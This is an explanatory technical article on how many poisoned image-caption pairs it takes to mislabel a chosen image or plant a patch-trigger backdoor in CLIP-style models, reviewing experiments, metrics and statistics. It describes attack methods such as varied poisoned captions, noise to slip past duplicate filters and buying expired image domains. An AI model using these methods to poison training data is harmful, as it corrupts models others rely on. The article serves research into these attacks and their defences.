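# How many poisoned image-text pairs it takes to cause targeted misclassification or plant a backdoor in CLIP-style models

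## CLIP training, the two attacks, and what a poison budget is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to match images with text. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) and trained the original model on 400 million image-caption pairs from public sources on the internet. Other developers have since used the method to train CLIP-style models on similar collections. Nobody reviews the pairs by hand before training, so a person who can publish images and captions online can get them into the training data and, by choosing them well, change what the model predicts. This is called data poisoning, and a pair that an attacker has placed or altered is a poisoned pair.

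*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of how many poisoned pairs it takes to attack a CLIP-style model. The 2022 conference version gives figures for a training set of 3 million pairs. Three poisoned pairs (0.0001%) can be enough to make the model give one chosen image a wrong label of the attacker's choice, though with so few the attack still fails in many trials. Planting a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's label to any image with a small patch on it, takes about 300 pairs (0.01%).

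### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $f$ turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed size, and the text encoder $g$ turns a caption into an embedding of the same size. The usual measure of how close an image is to a text is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If both embeddings have norm 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

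Training goes batch by batch. A batch of $N$ pairs $(x_1,t_1),\dots,(x_N,t_N)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $t_i$ its caption, allows $N \times N$ ways of putting an image with a caption. Only $N$ of them occur in the data; the other $N^2-N$ are mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs become more similar and the mismatches less so. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write out the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In slightly shorter notation it is

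$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
$$

where:

- $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embedding of image $i$, $f(x_i)$, and the embedding of caption $j$, $g(t_j)$, so $s_{ii}$ belongs to a real pair;
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a small positive number that the model learns along with everything else;
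- $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch.

The fraction with $s_{ij}$ in its denominator is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, given image $i$ and all $N$ captions. The fraction with $s_{ji}$ is the probability it assigns to the right image, given caption $i$ and all $N$ images. If all similarities are equal, both probabilities are $1/N$ and the loss is $\ln N$, or about 10.4 for the batches of 32,768 pairs that Radford and colleagues used. The loss falls towards zero as the similarities of the real pairs rise above those of the mismatched pairs.

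Temperature controls how much a small difference in cosine similarity affects the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07. At that value, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability.

This formula does not measure whether a caption is true. If the data pair a photograph of a dog with "a kid playing with a basketball", moving those two embeddings together lowers the loss, just as it would for a correctly captioned image. But training can bring them together by moving the image embedding, the caption embedding, or both, and an attacker who wants the image misclassified needs the image embedding to move. Carlini and Terzis therefore pair the image with a variety of captions about the target label, so that moving the one image embedding is a simpler way to lower the loss than moving every caption embedding separately.

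### Getting a label out of an embedding

The trained encoders produce embeddings, so a user who wants labels has to add a classification step. Carlini and Terzis test their targeted attack with two such steps, zero-shot classification and the linear probe.

In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short description of each class, typically "A photo of a {label}", and runs each description through the text encoder. The image gets the label whose description has the embedding closest to the image's. As an invented example, suppose every embedding has three numbers and length 1, and the image encoder maps a picture of a dog to (0.8, 0.6, 0).

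| Class description | Text embedding | Cosine similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94 |
| a photo of a cat | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80 |
| a photo of a basketball | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

The model classifies the picture as "dog". At a temperature of 0.07, the three similarities give probabilities of roughly 87%, 13% and 0.02%. If training on poisoned pairs moves the picture's embedding to (0, 0.8, 0.6) and leaves the text embeddings unchanged, its similarity to the dog description drops to 0.22, while its similarity is 0.77 to the cat description and 0.96 to the basketball description. The model then classifies the picture as "basketball", although the picture and the list of classes are the same as before.

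Real use differs mainly in scale. For ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 phrasings per class. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled images, and trains a linear classifier on them, which separates the classes with flat boundaries in embedding space. An attacker can fairly easily guess a zero-shot classifier's class descriptions and write similar captions. A linear probe is harder to plan for because its labelled images may not exist yet when the attacker acts. The attack carries over to the probe only if the poisoned image's embedding lies among those of genuine images of the target class.

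### Moving one image and teaching a rule

In targeted misclassification the attacker picks one image $x'$ and one wrong label $y'$, and wants the trained model to give $y'$ as the label of $x'$. The poisoned pairs are

$$
\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}
$$

where $C$ is a set of captions about $y'$. The image stays the same from pair to pair and only the caption changes. Other images should keep their usual labels, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal anything.

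The patch-trigger backdoor comes from work on ordinary image classifiers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street-sign classifier that took stop signs for speed limits whenever a special sticker was on the sign, and otherwise performed well. Carlini and Terzis carry the idea over to image-caption data. Writing $x \oplus b$ for image $x$ with patch $b$ pasted on, the poisoned pairs are

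$$
\mathcal{P} = \{(x_i \oplus b,\ c) : x_i \in X_0,\ c \in C\}
$$

where $X_0$ is a collection of different images. The attacker succeeds if the model later gives the target label to *any* image with the patch, including images that were never in the training data.

The two attacks pose quite different learning problems, although their sets of poisoned pairs look almost alike and Carlini and Terzis describe the backdoor as a poisoning attack with varied images. Targeted misclassification is close to pure memorisation. The attacker puts the target image itself into the training set with the wrong label in its caption, and relies on the model's tendency to overfit. The attack only has to move that one image's embedding, regardless of how the model classifies other images.

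A backdoor has to generalise across images, so patched pictures of a dog, a truck and a kitchen must all end up near the basketball descriptions, while the same pictures without the patch stay near their own descriptions. The patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture, which is evidence for the true label. The attacker therefore varies the images so that the patch is the only thing they reliably share. With only three poisoned pictures, a model could lower its loss just as well by memorising them and ignoring the patch.

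A patch helps the attacker because it is easy for the model to recognise. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, studied backdoors in models that learn from images alone. They suggest that the model can build a very good detector for the trigger because the trigger's appearance is rigid and hardly varies. Their hypothesis is about a related kind of training, but it fits the CLIP case too.

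The attacks also have different effects. Targeted misclassification produces a single wrong answer, and the attacker need not be present when the model gives it. A backdoor can produce any number of wrong answers, but someone has to put the patch on the image each time. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the need to alter the test image as a shortcoming of backdoors. Given these differences, the hundredfold gap between the two poison budgets is unsurprising, and the budgets should not be read as low and high estimates of the same quantity.

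### What the attacker can and cannot do

Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who can only add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training set and does not control the training itself. If a user later fits a linear probe, the attacker sees neither the labelled data nor the algorithm. This attacker is weaker than the one in BadNets, who trains the network and gives it to the victim.

Developers clean their data automatically, for instance by dropping very short captions, tiny images and duplicates. Carlini and Terzis argue that developers designed these filters to remove noisy data, not to stop an adversary. A targeted attack repeats one image, but they say that adding a little random noise to the image, or a few irrelevant words to the caption, gets it past an exact-match duplicate check without weakening the attack.

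Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker controls both the image and the caption in each poisoned pair, but one practical attack gives control of only the image. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Maintainers distribute many large public datasets as lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the domain behind an address expires, an attacker can buy it and serve a different image. By the paper's estimate, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of one dataset of 400 million pairs. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are part of the published list, and can only look for domains whose existing captions already suit the purpose.

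### Counts and fractions

A poison budget is the number of poisoned pairs that one attack uses. Researchers state it as a count or as a fraction of the training set. Huang and colleagues define the fraction as $M/(M+N)$, where $M$ is the number of poisoned pairs and $N$ is now the number of clean pairs, not the batch size. Dividing by $N$ alone gives nearly the same result when $M$ is much smaller than $N$. For example, 300 poisoned pairs added to 3 million clean ones are 0.009999% of the training set by the exact formula and 0.01% by the approximation.

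Three dataset sizes matter for the experiments. CC3M, the Conceptual Captions dataset, has about 3 million pairs. YFCC-15M has about 15 million, which Radford and colleagues got by filtering a collection of 100 million photographs to keep only those with English titles or descriptions in natural language. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, and according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use the open LAION datasets instead. One of these, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), matches CLIP's data in size.

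| Poisoned pairs | CC3M (3 million) | YFCC-15M (15 million) | LAION-400M (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) | 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) | 0.00000075% (1 in 133 million) |
| 300 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 0.000075% (1 in 1.3 million) |
| 1,000 | 0.033% (1 in 3,000) | 0.0067% (1 in 15,000) | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) |

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of pairs that are poisoned, a budget of 0.0001% means 400 pairs in LAION-400M, and 0.01% means 40,000. If it depends on the number of poisoned pairs, three and 300 pairs would still be enough at that size. An experiment on a single dataset size cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

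### The older yardsticks

Carlini and Terzis compare their budgets with a figure of about 1% of the training data for earlier clean-label attacks on supervised learning. In supervised learning every training image has a label, and in a clean-label attack the attacker may alter images but each one must still match its label. The figure is 0.1% for semi-supervised learning, where a model has a few labelled examples and guesses the labels of many unlabelled ones. It comes from *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021), which describes an attack that inserts a series of images fading gradually from a correctly labelled example into the target. The model extends the example's label from one image to the next until it mislabels the target.

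The 1% figure is more a convention than a measured minimum. Carlini writes that researchers had worked with it for over ten years. Carlini and Terzis cite two papers for it, but both used less in their main experiments. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, a budget they put below 0.1%, and had success rates of up to 60% when they retrained the whole network. Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of their total. For supervised backdoors in general, Huang and colleagues give a range of 1% to 10%.

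An attacker of a CLIP-style model can also write any caption, whereas a clean-label attacker must leave the labels correct. Shafahi and colleagues point out that controlling the labels makes attacks easy in supervised learning too, because the attacker can add the target image once with the wrong label and let the model overfit. So the drop from 1% to 0.01% or less partly reflects a stronger attacker and cannot all be attributed to a weakness of contrastive training.

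One per cent of CLIP's training data would be 4 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis considered an attack on that scale unrealistic, so they set out to test attacks with 100 to 10,000 times fewer poisoned pairs.

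## How the original experiments were run and how success was measured

To test an attack, Carlini and Terzis added poisoned pairs to a training set, trained a CLIP-style model on it from scratch and checked which labels the model gave. They used an open-source implementation of CLIP. Its image encoder was a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, and its text encoder was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each model in batches of 1,024 pairs for up to 30 epochs, or passes through the data, on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. The 2021 version of the paper lists 29.6 million parameters for the image encoder and 8.6 million for the text encoder. They also report stopping a run early if the model no longer improved on held-out data.

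At this batch size, one pass through CC3M takes about 2,930 batches. Over all 30 epochs, a model trains on each poisoned pair 30 times, so three poisoned pairs account for 90 of about 90 million training examples. The three pairs rarely fall into the same batch, and even with 300 poisoned pairs, only about one batch in ten contains any. In both cases, a batch with any poisoned pairs usually has just one, among about a thousand ordinary pairs.

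For each targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis picked a random target image from CC3M's validation set, which the models otherwise don't train on, and a random wrong label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The results therefore don't depend on picking easy cases, such as passing off one breed of dog as another. For captions, Carlini and Terzis either searched the training set for ones containing the label or reused CLIP's own 80 ImageNet phrasings. Searching for "basketball" turns up good examples ("basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team") and some misleading ones, such as a caption about a hoop with no net. Reusing CLIP's phrasings assumes the attacker knows how the user will describe the classes.

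The backdoor experiments used only captions from the training set. The trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch, which covered about half a per cent of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

In the conference version, Carlini and Terzis report that none of their poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one. That accuracy was low even without poisoning. The documentation of *OpenCLIP*, an open-source implementation of CLIP, lists 22.2% on ImageNet for a larger ResNet trained on CC3M and 31.3% for OpenAI's model trained on a subset of YFCC, whereas OpenAI's best model reached 76.2%. If a model mislabels about four images in five without any attack, a wrong label alone doesn't show that the poisoning worked. Carlini and Terzis therefore count an attack as successful only if the model gives the label they picked in advance. A clean model would give a random image a randomly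 chosen label only about once in a thousand times.

### The cost of a model

Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on YFCC-15M, according to the conference version. On eight GPUs, that is about half a day for CC3M and just over three days for YFCC-15M. In the 2021 version, which used only CC3M, Carlini and Terzis reported 48 GPU-hours per model and a total of 20,000 for the more than 400 models they trained.

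One model is not enough to estimate an attack's success rate. Training starts from random weights and goes through the pairs in random order, and each targeted attack has its own random image and label, so the same number of poisoned pairs can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Training 32 models, the number Carlini and Terzis used to estimate success rates, takes 3,200 GPU-hours on CC3M and 19,200 on YFCC-15M. Even 32 is a small sample, since measuring a success rate near 40% to within five percentage points takes about 370 independent trials. With one attack per model, this would take 37,000 GPU-hours on CC3M, nearly twice the computing used for the entire 2021 version.

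The conference version also contains the calculation 3 × 32 × 12 ≈ 10,000 GPU-hours, but the product is 1,152. If 12 is the number of hours one model takes on eight GPUs, the calculation is missing a factor of 8. The total is then 9,216, which agrees with the figure of about 100 GPU-hours per model.

Testing several targeted attacks on one model reduces the number of models that need to be trained. In the 2021 version, Carlini and Terzis ran ten attacks on each model, each with its own target image, wrong label and poisoned pairs, and put the pairs for all ten in the same training set. Attacks on different images should hardly interfere with each other, and even ten attacks of 512 pairs each, the largest budget in that experiment, make up only 0.17% of CC3M.

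The ten results aren't quite independent, though, because all ten attacks share the same starting weights and training run. If a run produces a model that memorises more than usual, all ten are more likely to succeed. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attacks per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same model. If $\rho$ were 0.1, ten attacks in each of 32 models would be equivalent to about 168 independent trials instead of 320. Carlini and Terzis do not report this correlation.

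### Rank and top-5 success

In the 2021 version, Carlini and Terzis first measured success by the mean rank of the target label. One trial is one target image in one trained model. The classifier orders the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how well they fit the image, and the target label scores 999 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last. The mean rank is the average of these scores over all trials. An attack therefore gets partial credit for moving the image closer to the target label, which seems useful when each trial takes a lot of compute.

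In practice, a few failed trials dominate the mean rank. If the target label comes first in nine trials out of ten and last in the tenth, the mean rank is 899, with a standard deviation of 300 between trials. An attack that always ranked the target label behind exactly 100 others would have the same mean rank but would never succeed. Carlini and Terzis found the variance too high to draw firm conclusions.

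Carlini and Terzis therefore added a yes-or-no measure, which counts a trial as a success if the target label is among the classifier's top five. All failures count the same, whether the label ranked sixth or last, and the variance of a single trial can't exceed 0.25. But a yes or no carries less information than a rank, so this measure needs more trials. They put ten attacks in each model to get those trials without training a separate model for each one.

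Top-5 success is a lenient test. If the model's five best labels for a picture are, in order, dog, wolf, fox, basketball and cat, an attack targeting "basketball" counts as a success, although an ordinary user would see only "dog". The 2021 version's claim of 60% success with two poisoned pairs appears to use this test, because top-5 success is the only success probability that Carlini and Terzis plot there. If so, the 60% figure isn't comparable with the conference version's figure of about 40% with three pairs, which counts only cases where the target label comes first.

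### Top-1 success and its margin of error

For the main success rates in the conference version, Carlini and Terzis use top-1 success, which requires the target label to rank above all 999 others. This is closest to what the attacker wants, since the top label is the answer the user gets. However, it doesn't count near misses, so an attack that raises the target label to second place is scored the same as one that had no effect. The rate is also an average over random images and labels, and some combinations are probably much easier to attack than others.

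Thirteen successes in 32 trials is a rate of 41%, but an attack with a considerably higher or lower true rate could easily produce the same result by luck. Wilson's method gives a range of plausible true rates and works tolerably well for small numbers of trials:

$$
\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{k^2}{2n}\pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{k^2}{n}}
$$

where:

- $\hat p$ is the observed success rate;
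- $n$ is the number of independent trials;
- $k$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

With $\hat p = 13/32$ and $n = 32$, this is (0.466 ± 0.180)/1.120, or roughly 26% to 58%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a similar interval of 24% to 58%, but it is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. After 32 failures in 32 trials, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work.

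| Successes | Independent trials | Observed rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| 13 | 32 | 41% | 26% to 58% |
| 130 | 320 | 41% | 35% to 46% |

Comparisons between budgets are even less certain. If an attack succeeded 13 times out of 32 (41%) with one budget and 19 times out of 32 (59%) with a larger one, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

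It isn't clear from the conference version how many trials each targeted success rate is based on. Carlini and Terzis mention 32 models in total for the targeted attacks but do not state how many target images each model had. Several per model seems likely, because they report results for many budgets. If each budget had one target in each of the 32 models, the interval for 13 successes would be 26% to 58%. With ten targets per model, it would narrow to the 35% to 46% in the last row of the table, but it would be wider than that if attacks in the same model tended to succeed together.

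### Why each backdoor needs its own model

Carlini and Terzis write that they could not run several backdoor attacks in one training run, so they had to do ten times as much training. This is probably because backdoors, unlike targeted attacks, would interfere with each other. If two backdoors used the same patch with different labels, a patched picture would have to be closest to both the basketball descriptions and the banana descriptions, which is impossible. Experiments that use the same patch and label but different numbers of poisoned pairs can't share a model either, because 75 pairs for one and 300 for another would create a single backdoor with 375.

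Using different patches with different labels would avoid the contradiction, but the model might then learn a feature the patches share, such as sharp-edged squares. In that case, the experiment would no longer measure what a single attacker can do with a given number of poisoned pairs.

In the conference version, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each backdoor configuration whose success rate they measured. Training three such sets of 32 on CC3M took about 9,600 GPU-hours.

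The original paper does not state how the patched images were counted. A targeted attack has only one image to check, but a backdoored model can be tested on thousands of patched images. A success rate of 50% over 32 models might mean that the patch works on every image in half of the models, or on half of the images in every model. In the first case, the attack has either worked or failed by the end of training, and trying other images won't help. In the second, an attacker whose first image fails can patch another one.

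### The backdoor z-score

In the 2021 version, averaging over 32 models for every point on the graph had still left wide margins of error for the targeted attacks, and backdoors were ten times as expensive to repeat. To compare backdoor settings such as patch size and placement, Carlini and Terzis therefore introduced another measure, the backdoor z-score. It compares two averages: the similarity between the embeddings of two patched images, and the similarity between those of two ordinary images. As a z-score it should be

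$$
Z=\frac{\mu_b-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}
$$

where:

- $\mu_b$ is the mean cosine similarity between pairs of different images that both have the patch;
- $\mu_0$ is the mean cosine similarity between pairs of ordinary images;
- $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary images.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes models comparable, because a given rise in similarity is less remarkable in a model where the similarity between ordinary images already varies a lot.

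Carlini and Terzis give an example in which 0.01% of CC3M was poisoned. Pairs of patched images had an average similarity of 0.78, while pairs of ordinary images typically had a similarity of 0.1. Carlini and Terzis describe this gap as five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. They found that the similarities of ordinary images closely follow a normal curve, on which only about one pair in 3.5 million would be that far above the mean by chance.

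The paper's formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which is probably a slip. With a variance of 0.136² = 0.0185, the formula would give 0.68/0.0185, or about 37. But the z-scores that Carlini and Terzis report for their full-size model in one experiment lie between 5.1 and 5.9, which fits division by the standard deviation. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the highest possible z-score for the model in the example is (1 − 0.1)/0.136 = 6.6, so a score of five is already close to the maximum.

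One trial is now one trained model. Its score is an average over many pairs of images (1,000 images would make almost 500,000 pairs), so random variation from individual images mostly averages out. Results still vary between training runs. Carlini and Terzis trained eight models for each data point, which took 800 GPU-hours at 100 per model, instead of 3,200.

The drawback of the z-score is that its formula doesn't include the attacker's label. If all patched pictures had embeddings close together but far from every basketball description, the z-score would be just as high, but the attack would fail. Carlini and Terzis defend the measure with an experiment on pairs of ImageNet images, in which the probability that two images get the same label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. They conclude that the z-score directly measures attack success, but the experiment doesn't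 show that the label patched images share would be the attacker's. The attacker's label is the most plausible candidate because every poisoned caption is about it, but confirming this requires running the classifier.

The z-score isn't proportional to the success rate either. Suppose half of all patched pictures move into a tight cluster, with a similarity of 0.78 to each other, and the other half are unaffected by the patch and keep a similarity of 0.1 to everything. Only a quarter of the pairs have both pictures in the cluster, so the average similarity is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.27. The z-score is then 1.25, a quarter of the full score, even though the attack worked on half of the pictures. A z-score of 2.5 might mean that 71% of the pictures are in the cluster, or that all of them have moved part of the way and perhaps few have changed label.

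### Counting images instead of models

Later studies of backdoors mostly train one model for each setting and test it on many patched images. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack success rate as the share of patched ImageNet validation images from other classes that the model gives the target label. The target label is "banana", which leaves 49,950 of the 50,000 validation images. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses the same target label and nearly the same definition. It does not mention excluding real bananas, but this hardly affects the rate because they make up only 50 of the 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues also report a single success rate for each type of trigger, such as 96.9% for a patch with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned.

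Such figures look very precise. With 49,950 test images, a success rate of 95% has a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points. But this covers only the choice of test images. If someone trains $K$ models and tests each on $M$ patched images, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

$$
\frac{\sigma_m^2}{K}+\frac{w}{KM}
$$

where:

- $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate from one trained model to the next;
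- $w$ is the average over models of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate of a model.

Adding test images shrinks only the second term, so with one model the first term stays at $\sigma_m^2$. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of five points, the rate measured from a single model would be uncertain by about ten points either way, even with a million test images.

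Results from Bansal and colleagues hint at such variation between training runs. They trained three models with 1,500 poisoned pairs each and different amounts of clean data. The success rates were 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94%, with the lowest for the middle-sized dataset. The choice of test images can't explain a gap of about one point, because it adds a margin of error of only about 0.1 points. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation than a real dip at the middle size, but three models are too few to be sure.

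Each targeted attack has only one test image, so a study that trains a single model has to include several attacks to measure a success rate. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) say in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that they did this because repeating the procedure with 32 models would have taken 3,200 GPU-hours. They chose 16 target images, made 50 poisoned pairs for each, trained one model on a million pairs and counted how many of the 16 images got the attacker's label. Without a defense, 15 of the 16 did (93.75%). Even if these count as independent trials, the 95% interval runs from 72% to 99%.

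Yang and colleagues say their success rate will be at least as high as with separately trained models. They give no reason, and if the attacks don't affect each other, the expected rate should be the same. The poison budget here is 50 pairs (0.005% of the training set), although the set contains 800 poisoned pairs in total (0.08%).

Yang and colleagues tested their backdoor by adding the trigger patch to 300 random ImageNet images, and an undefended model classified 78% of them as the target label. Given the sampling of images, the interval for that model's rate is 73% to 82%. To estimate how often the same attack would work in newly trained models, each model counts as one trial. By Wilson's method, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%, and eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a rate as low as 68%.

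## Targeted misclassification with three pairs in three million

When Carlini and Terzis added three poisoned pairs to CC3M, the model trained on it gave the target image the attacker's label in about 40% of trials. To get a photograph of a dog labeled "basketball", an attacker would pair that photograph with three different sentences about basketball. Carlini and Terzis call the attack "completely straightforward" and say it directly follows how poisoning works on supervised classifiers.

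The attack fails if the model fits the poisoned pairs by moving the captions' embeddings instead of the target image's, because the image then keeps its correct label. This can't happen in supervised learning, where labels are fixed.

### Which embedding moves

Suppose a batch contains one poisoned pair. Ignoring the rule that embeddings have length 1, the half of the loss that matches images to captions pushes the target image's embedding in proportion to

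$$
\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,(v-\bar v)
$$

where:

- $v$ is the embedding of the poisoned caption;
- $\bar v$ is the average embedding of the other captions in the batch, weighted by how probable the model finds each of them for this image;
- $p$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the poisoned caption;
- $\tau$ is the temperature.

Training on a poisoned pair pushes the image towards the poisoned caption and away from captions that the model scores as better matches, such as genuine ones about dogs. The push is strongest when the model gives the poisoned pairing a low probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.001, the factor $1-p$ is 0.999, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary pair that the model already matches with 90% confidence. Other things being equal, a poisoned pair starts with about ten times the push of a well-learned ordinary pair, which partly explains why a handful can matter.

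The half of the loss that matches captions to images has the same form with the roles swapped, so it pushes the caption towards the image. The loss therefore doesn't favour the outcome the attacker wants.

If the attacker repeated a single caption three times, training could match the pair as easily by moving the caption's embedding as by moving the image's. With three different captions, the image's embedding is pushed towards a caption three times per epoch, while each caption's embedding is pushed towards the image only once. The text encoder also uses the same weights to process captions of real basketball pictures, so moving the general concept of basketball towards a dog would raise the loss on those genuine pairs.

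Variety also affects where the image ends up. As a simple model, suppose that every basketball caption has a component of size $a$ along a direction that all such captions share, and that the rest of its embedding is peculiar to it and at right angles to the rest of every other. An image that is equally close to $m$ of these captions lies along their average, and its cosine similarity to the shared direction is

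$$
\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+(1-a^2)/m}}
$$

With $a = 0.6$, an invented value, this is 0.60 for one caption, 0.79 for three and 0.98 for 35. Using 512 captions adds only 0.02 more. A zero-shot class description such as "a photo of a basketball" consists almost entirely of the shared part. So in this model, a few varied captions bring the image much closer to the description than one caption does, and captions beyond the first few dozen add little.

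Carlini and Terzis argue for varied captions in the 2021 version but don't test them against one repeated caption. In their paper on defending CLIP, Yang and colleagues write that a diverse caption set "ensures" that the attack poisons the image encoder and not the projection layers, the final layers that map each encoder's output into the shared embedding space. Experiments on related questions suggest that this claim is too strong.

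Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured how strongly a CLIP-style model memorises a given pair by comparing how closely its image and caption align in models trained with and without that pair. When they shuffled the captions of 500 out of 5,000 pairs, those 500 scored 0.586 on average, against 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones. So a CLIP-style model memorises wrong captions more strongly than right ones. But the text encoder did more of the memorising than the image encoder, which is the opposite of what the attacker needs.

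They then trained with five truthful captions per image instead of one, and the average score fell from 0.438 to 0.423. This fits the idea that variety makes the model learn less about individual captions and more about what they have in common. But the drop is small, and they trained the models on COCO, a much smaller dataset than CC3M, in batches of only 128 pairs.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether an attack needs both encoders. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model on a small dataset containing 125 poisoned pairs, which matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. They then searched with new captions about sheep and counted how often an aeroplane picture appeared among the ten closest images.

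| Encoders that could change | Sheep captions with an aeroplane in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Both | 93.6% |
| Image encoder only | 92.0% |
| Text encoder only | 91.2% |
| Neither | 3.2% |

When both encoders were trained, the image embeddings moved further than the text embeddings. But the attack worked almost as well when only the text encoder was trained, so a model can fit poisoned pairs well with either encoder.

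For image search, it doesn't matter which encoder the poisoning changes, because the caption and the image only have to end up close together. Carlini and Terzis note in a footnote that the difficulty disappears if the attacker doesn't mind whether the image or the text is wrong. They confirmed that attacks on the text encoder also work, but chose to attack the image encoder because most earlier research did.

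### Found captions and CLIP's own prompts

Carlini and Terzis expected CLIP's 80 ImageNet phrasings to work better than captions found by searching the training set for the label, since a zero-shot classifier compares the image with those phrasings. But in the 2021 version, the phrasings did not raise the success rate by a statistically significant amount, though they halved the variance.

Misleading captions could account for the difference in variance. If a fifth of the captions that contain the word "basketball" are about something else, about one in ten random sets of three captions will have a misleading majority, but a set of 30 almost never will. The phrasings avoid this problem because each is about the label and little else.

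Each source supplies a limited number of captions. An attack with 512 pairs has to use each of the 80 phrasings six or seven times, and Carlini and Terzis say they repeated phrasings as necessary. A search can only find captions that people have written about the label, and many labels have few.

Researchers still build poisoned pairs in the same two ways. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes searching for captions that contain the label, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) lists both methods. Both papers are about defences against what is still largely the original attack.

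The figure of three counts only pairs that the model trains on. An attacker might have to publish more than three to get three into the training set, because dataset builders lose some images to dead links and remove others as near-duplicates. The experiments avoid these losses by adding the pairs directly to the training set.

### Ninety presentations among ninety million

With three poisoned pairs, the target image appears 90 times during training. This count grows in proportion to the number of poisoned pairs, and it is proportionally lower if training stops early.

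| Poisoned pairs in CC3M | Share of the training set | Presentations of the target in 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 30 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 90 |
| 35 | 0.0012% | 1,050 |
| 512 | 0.017% | 15,360 |

Poisoning one pair in a million gives the attacker more influence over the target image than the fraction suggests. Carlini and Terzis took their targets from CC3M's validation set, so no clean pair in the training data contains the target image, and the attacker writes all of its captions. The clean captions of similar images work against the attack. For a dog photo, thousands of pictures of other dogs teach the image encoder to place dogs near captions about dogs. If the training data also contained the target with its correct caption, the attack would presumably be harder, because that pair would pull the image back toward the correct caption once per epoch.

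In a batch of 1,024, each presentation pulls the target image towards its poisoned caption and pushes it away from the 1,023 other captions. Over 90 presentations this adds up to about 92,000 comparisons with other captions, almost all of them unrelated to basketball. Some of these captions are about dogs, and pushing the image away from them weakens its association with its true class.

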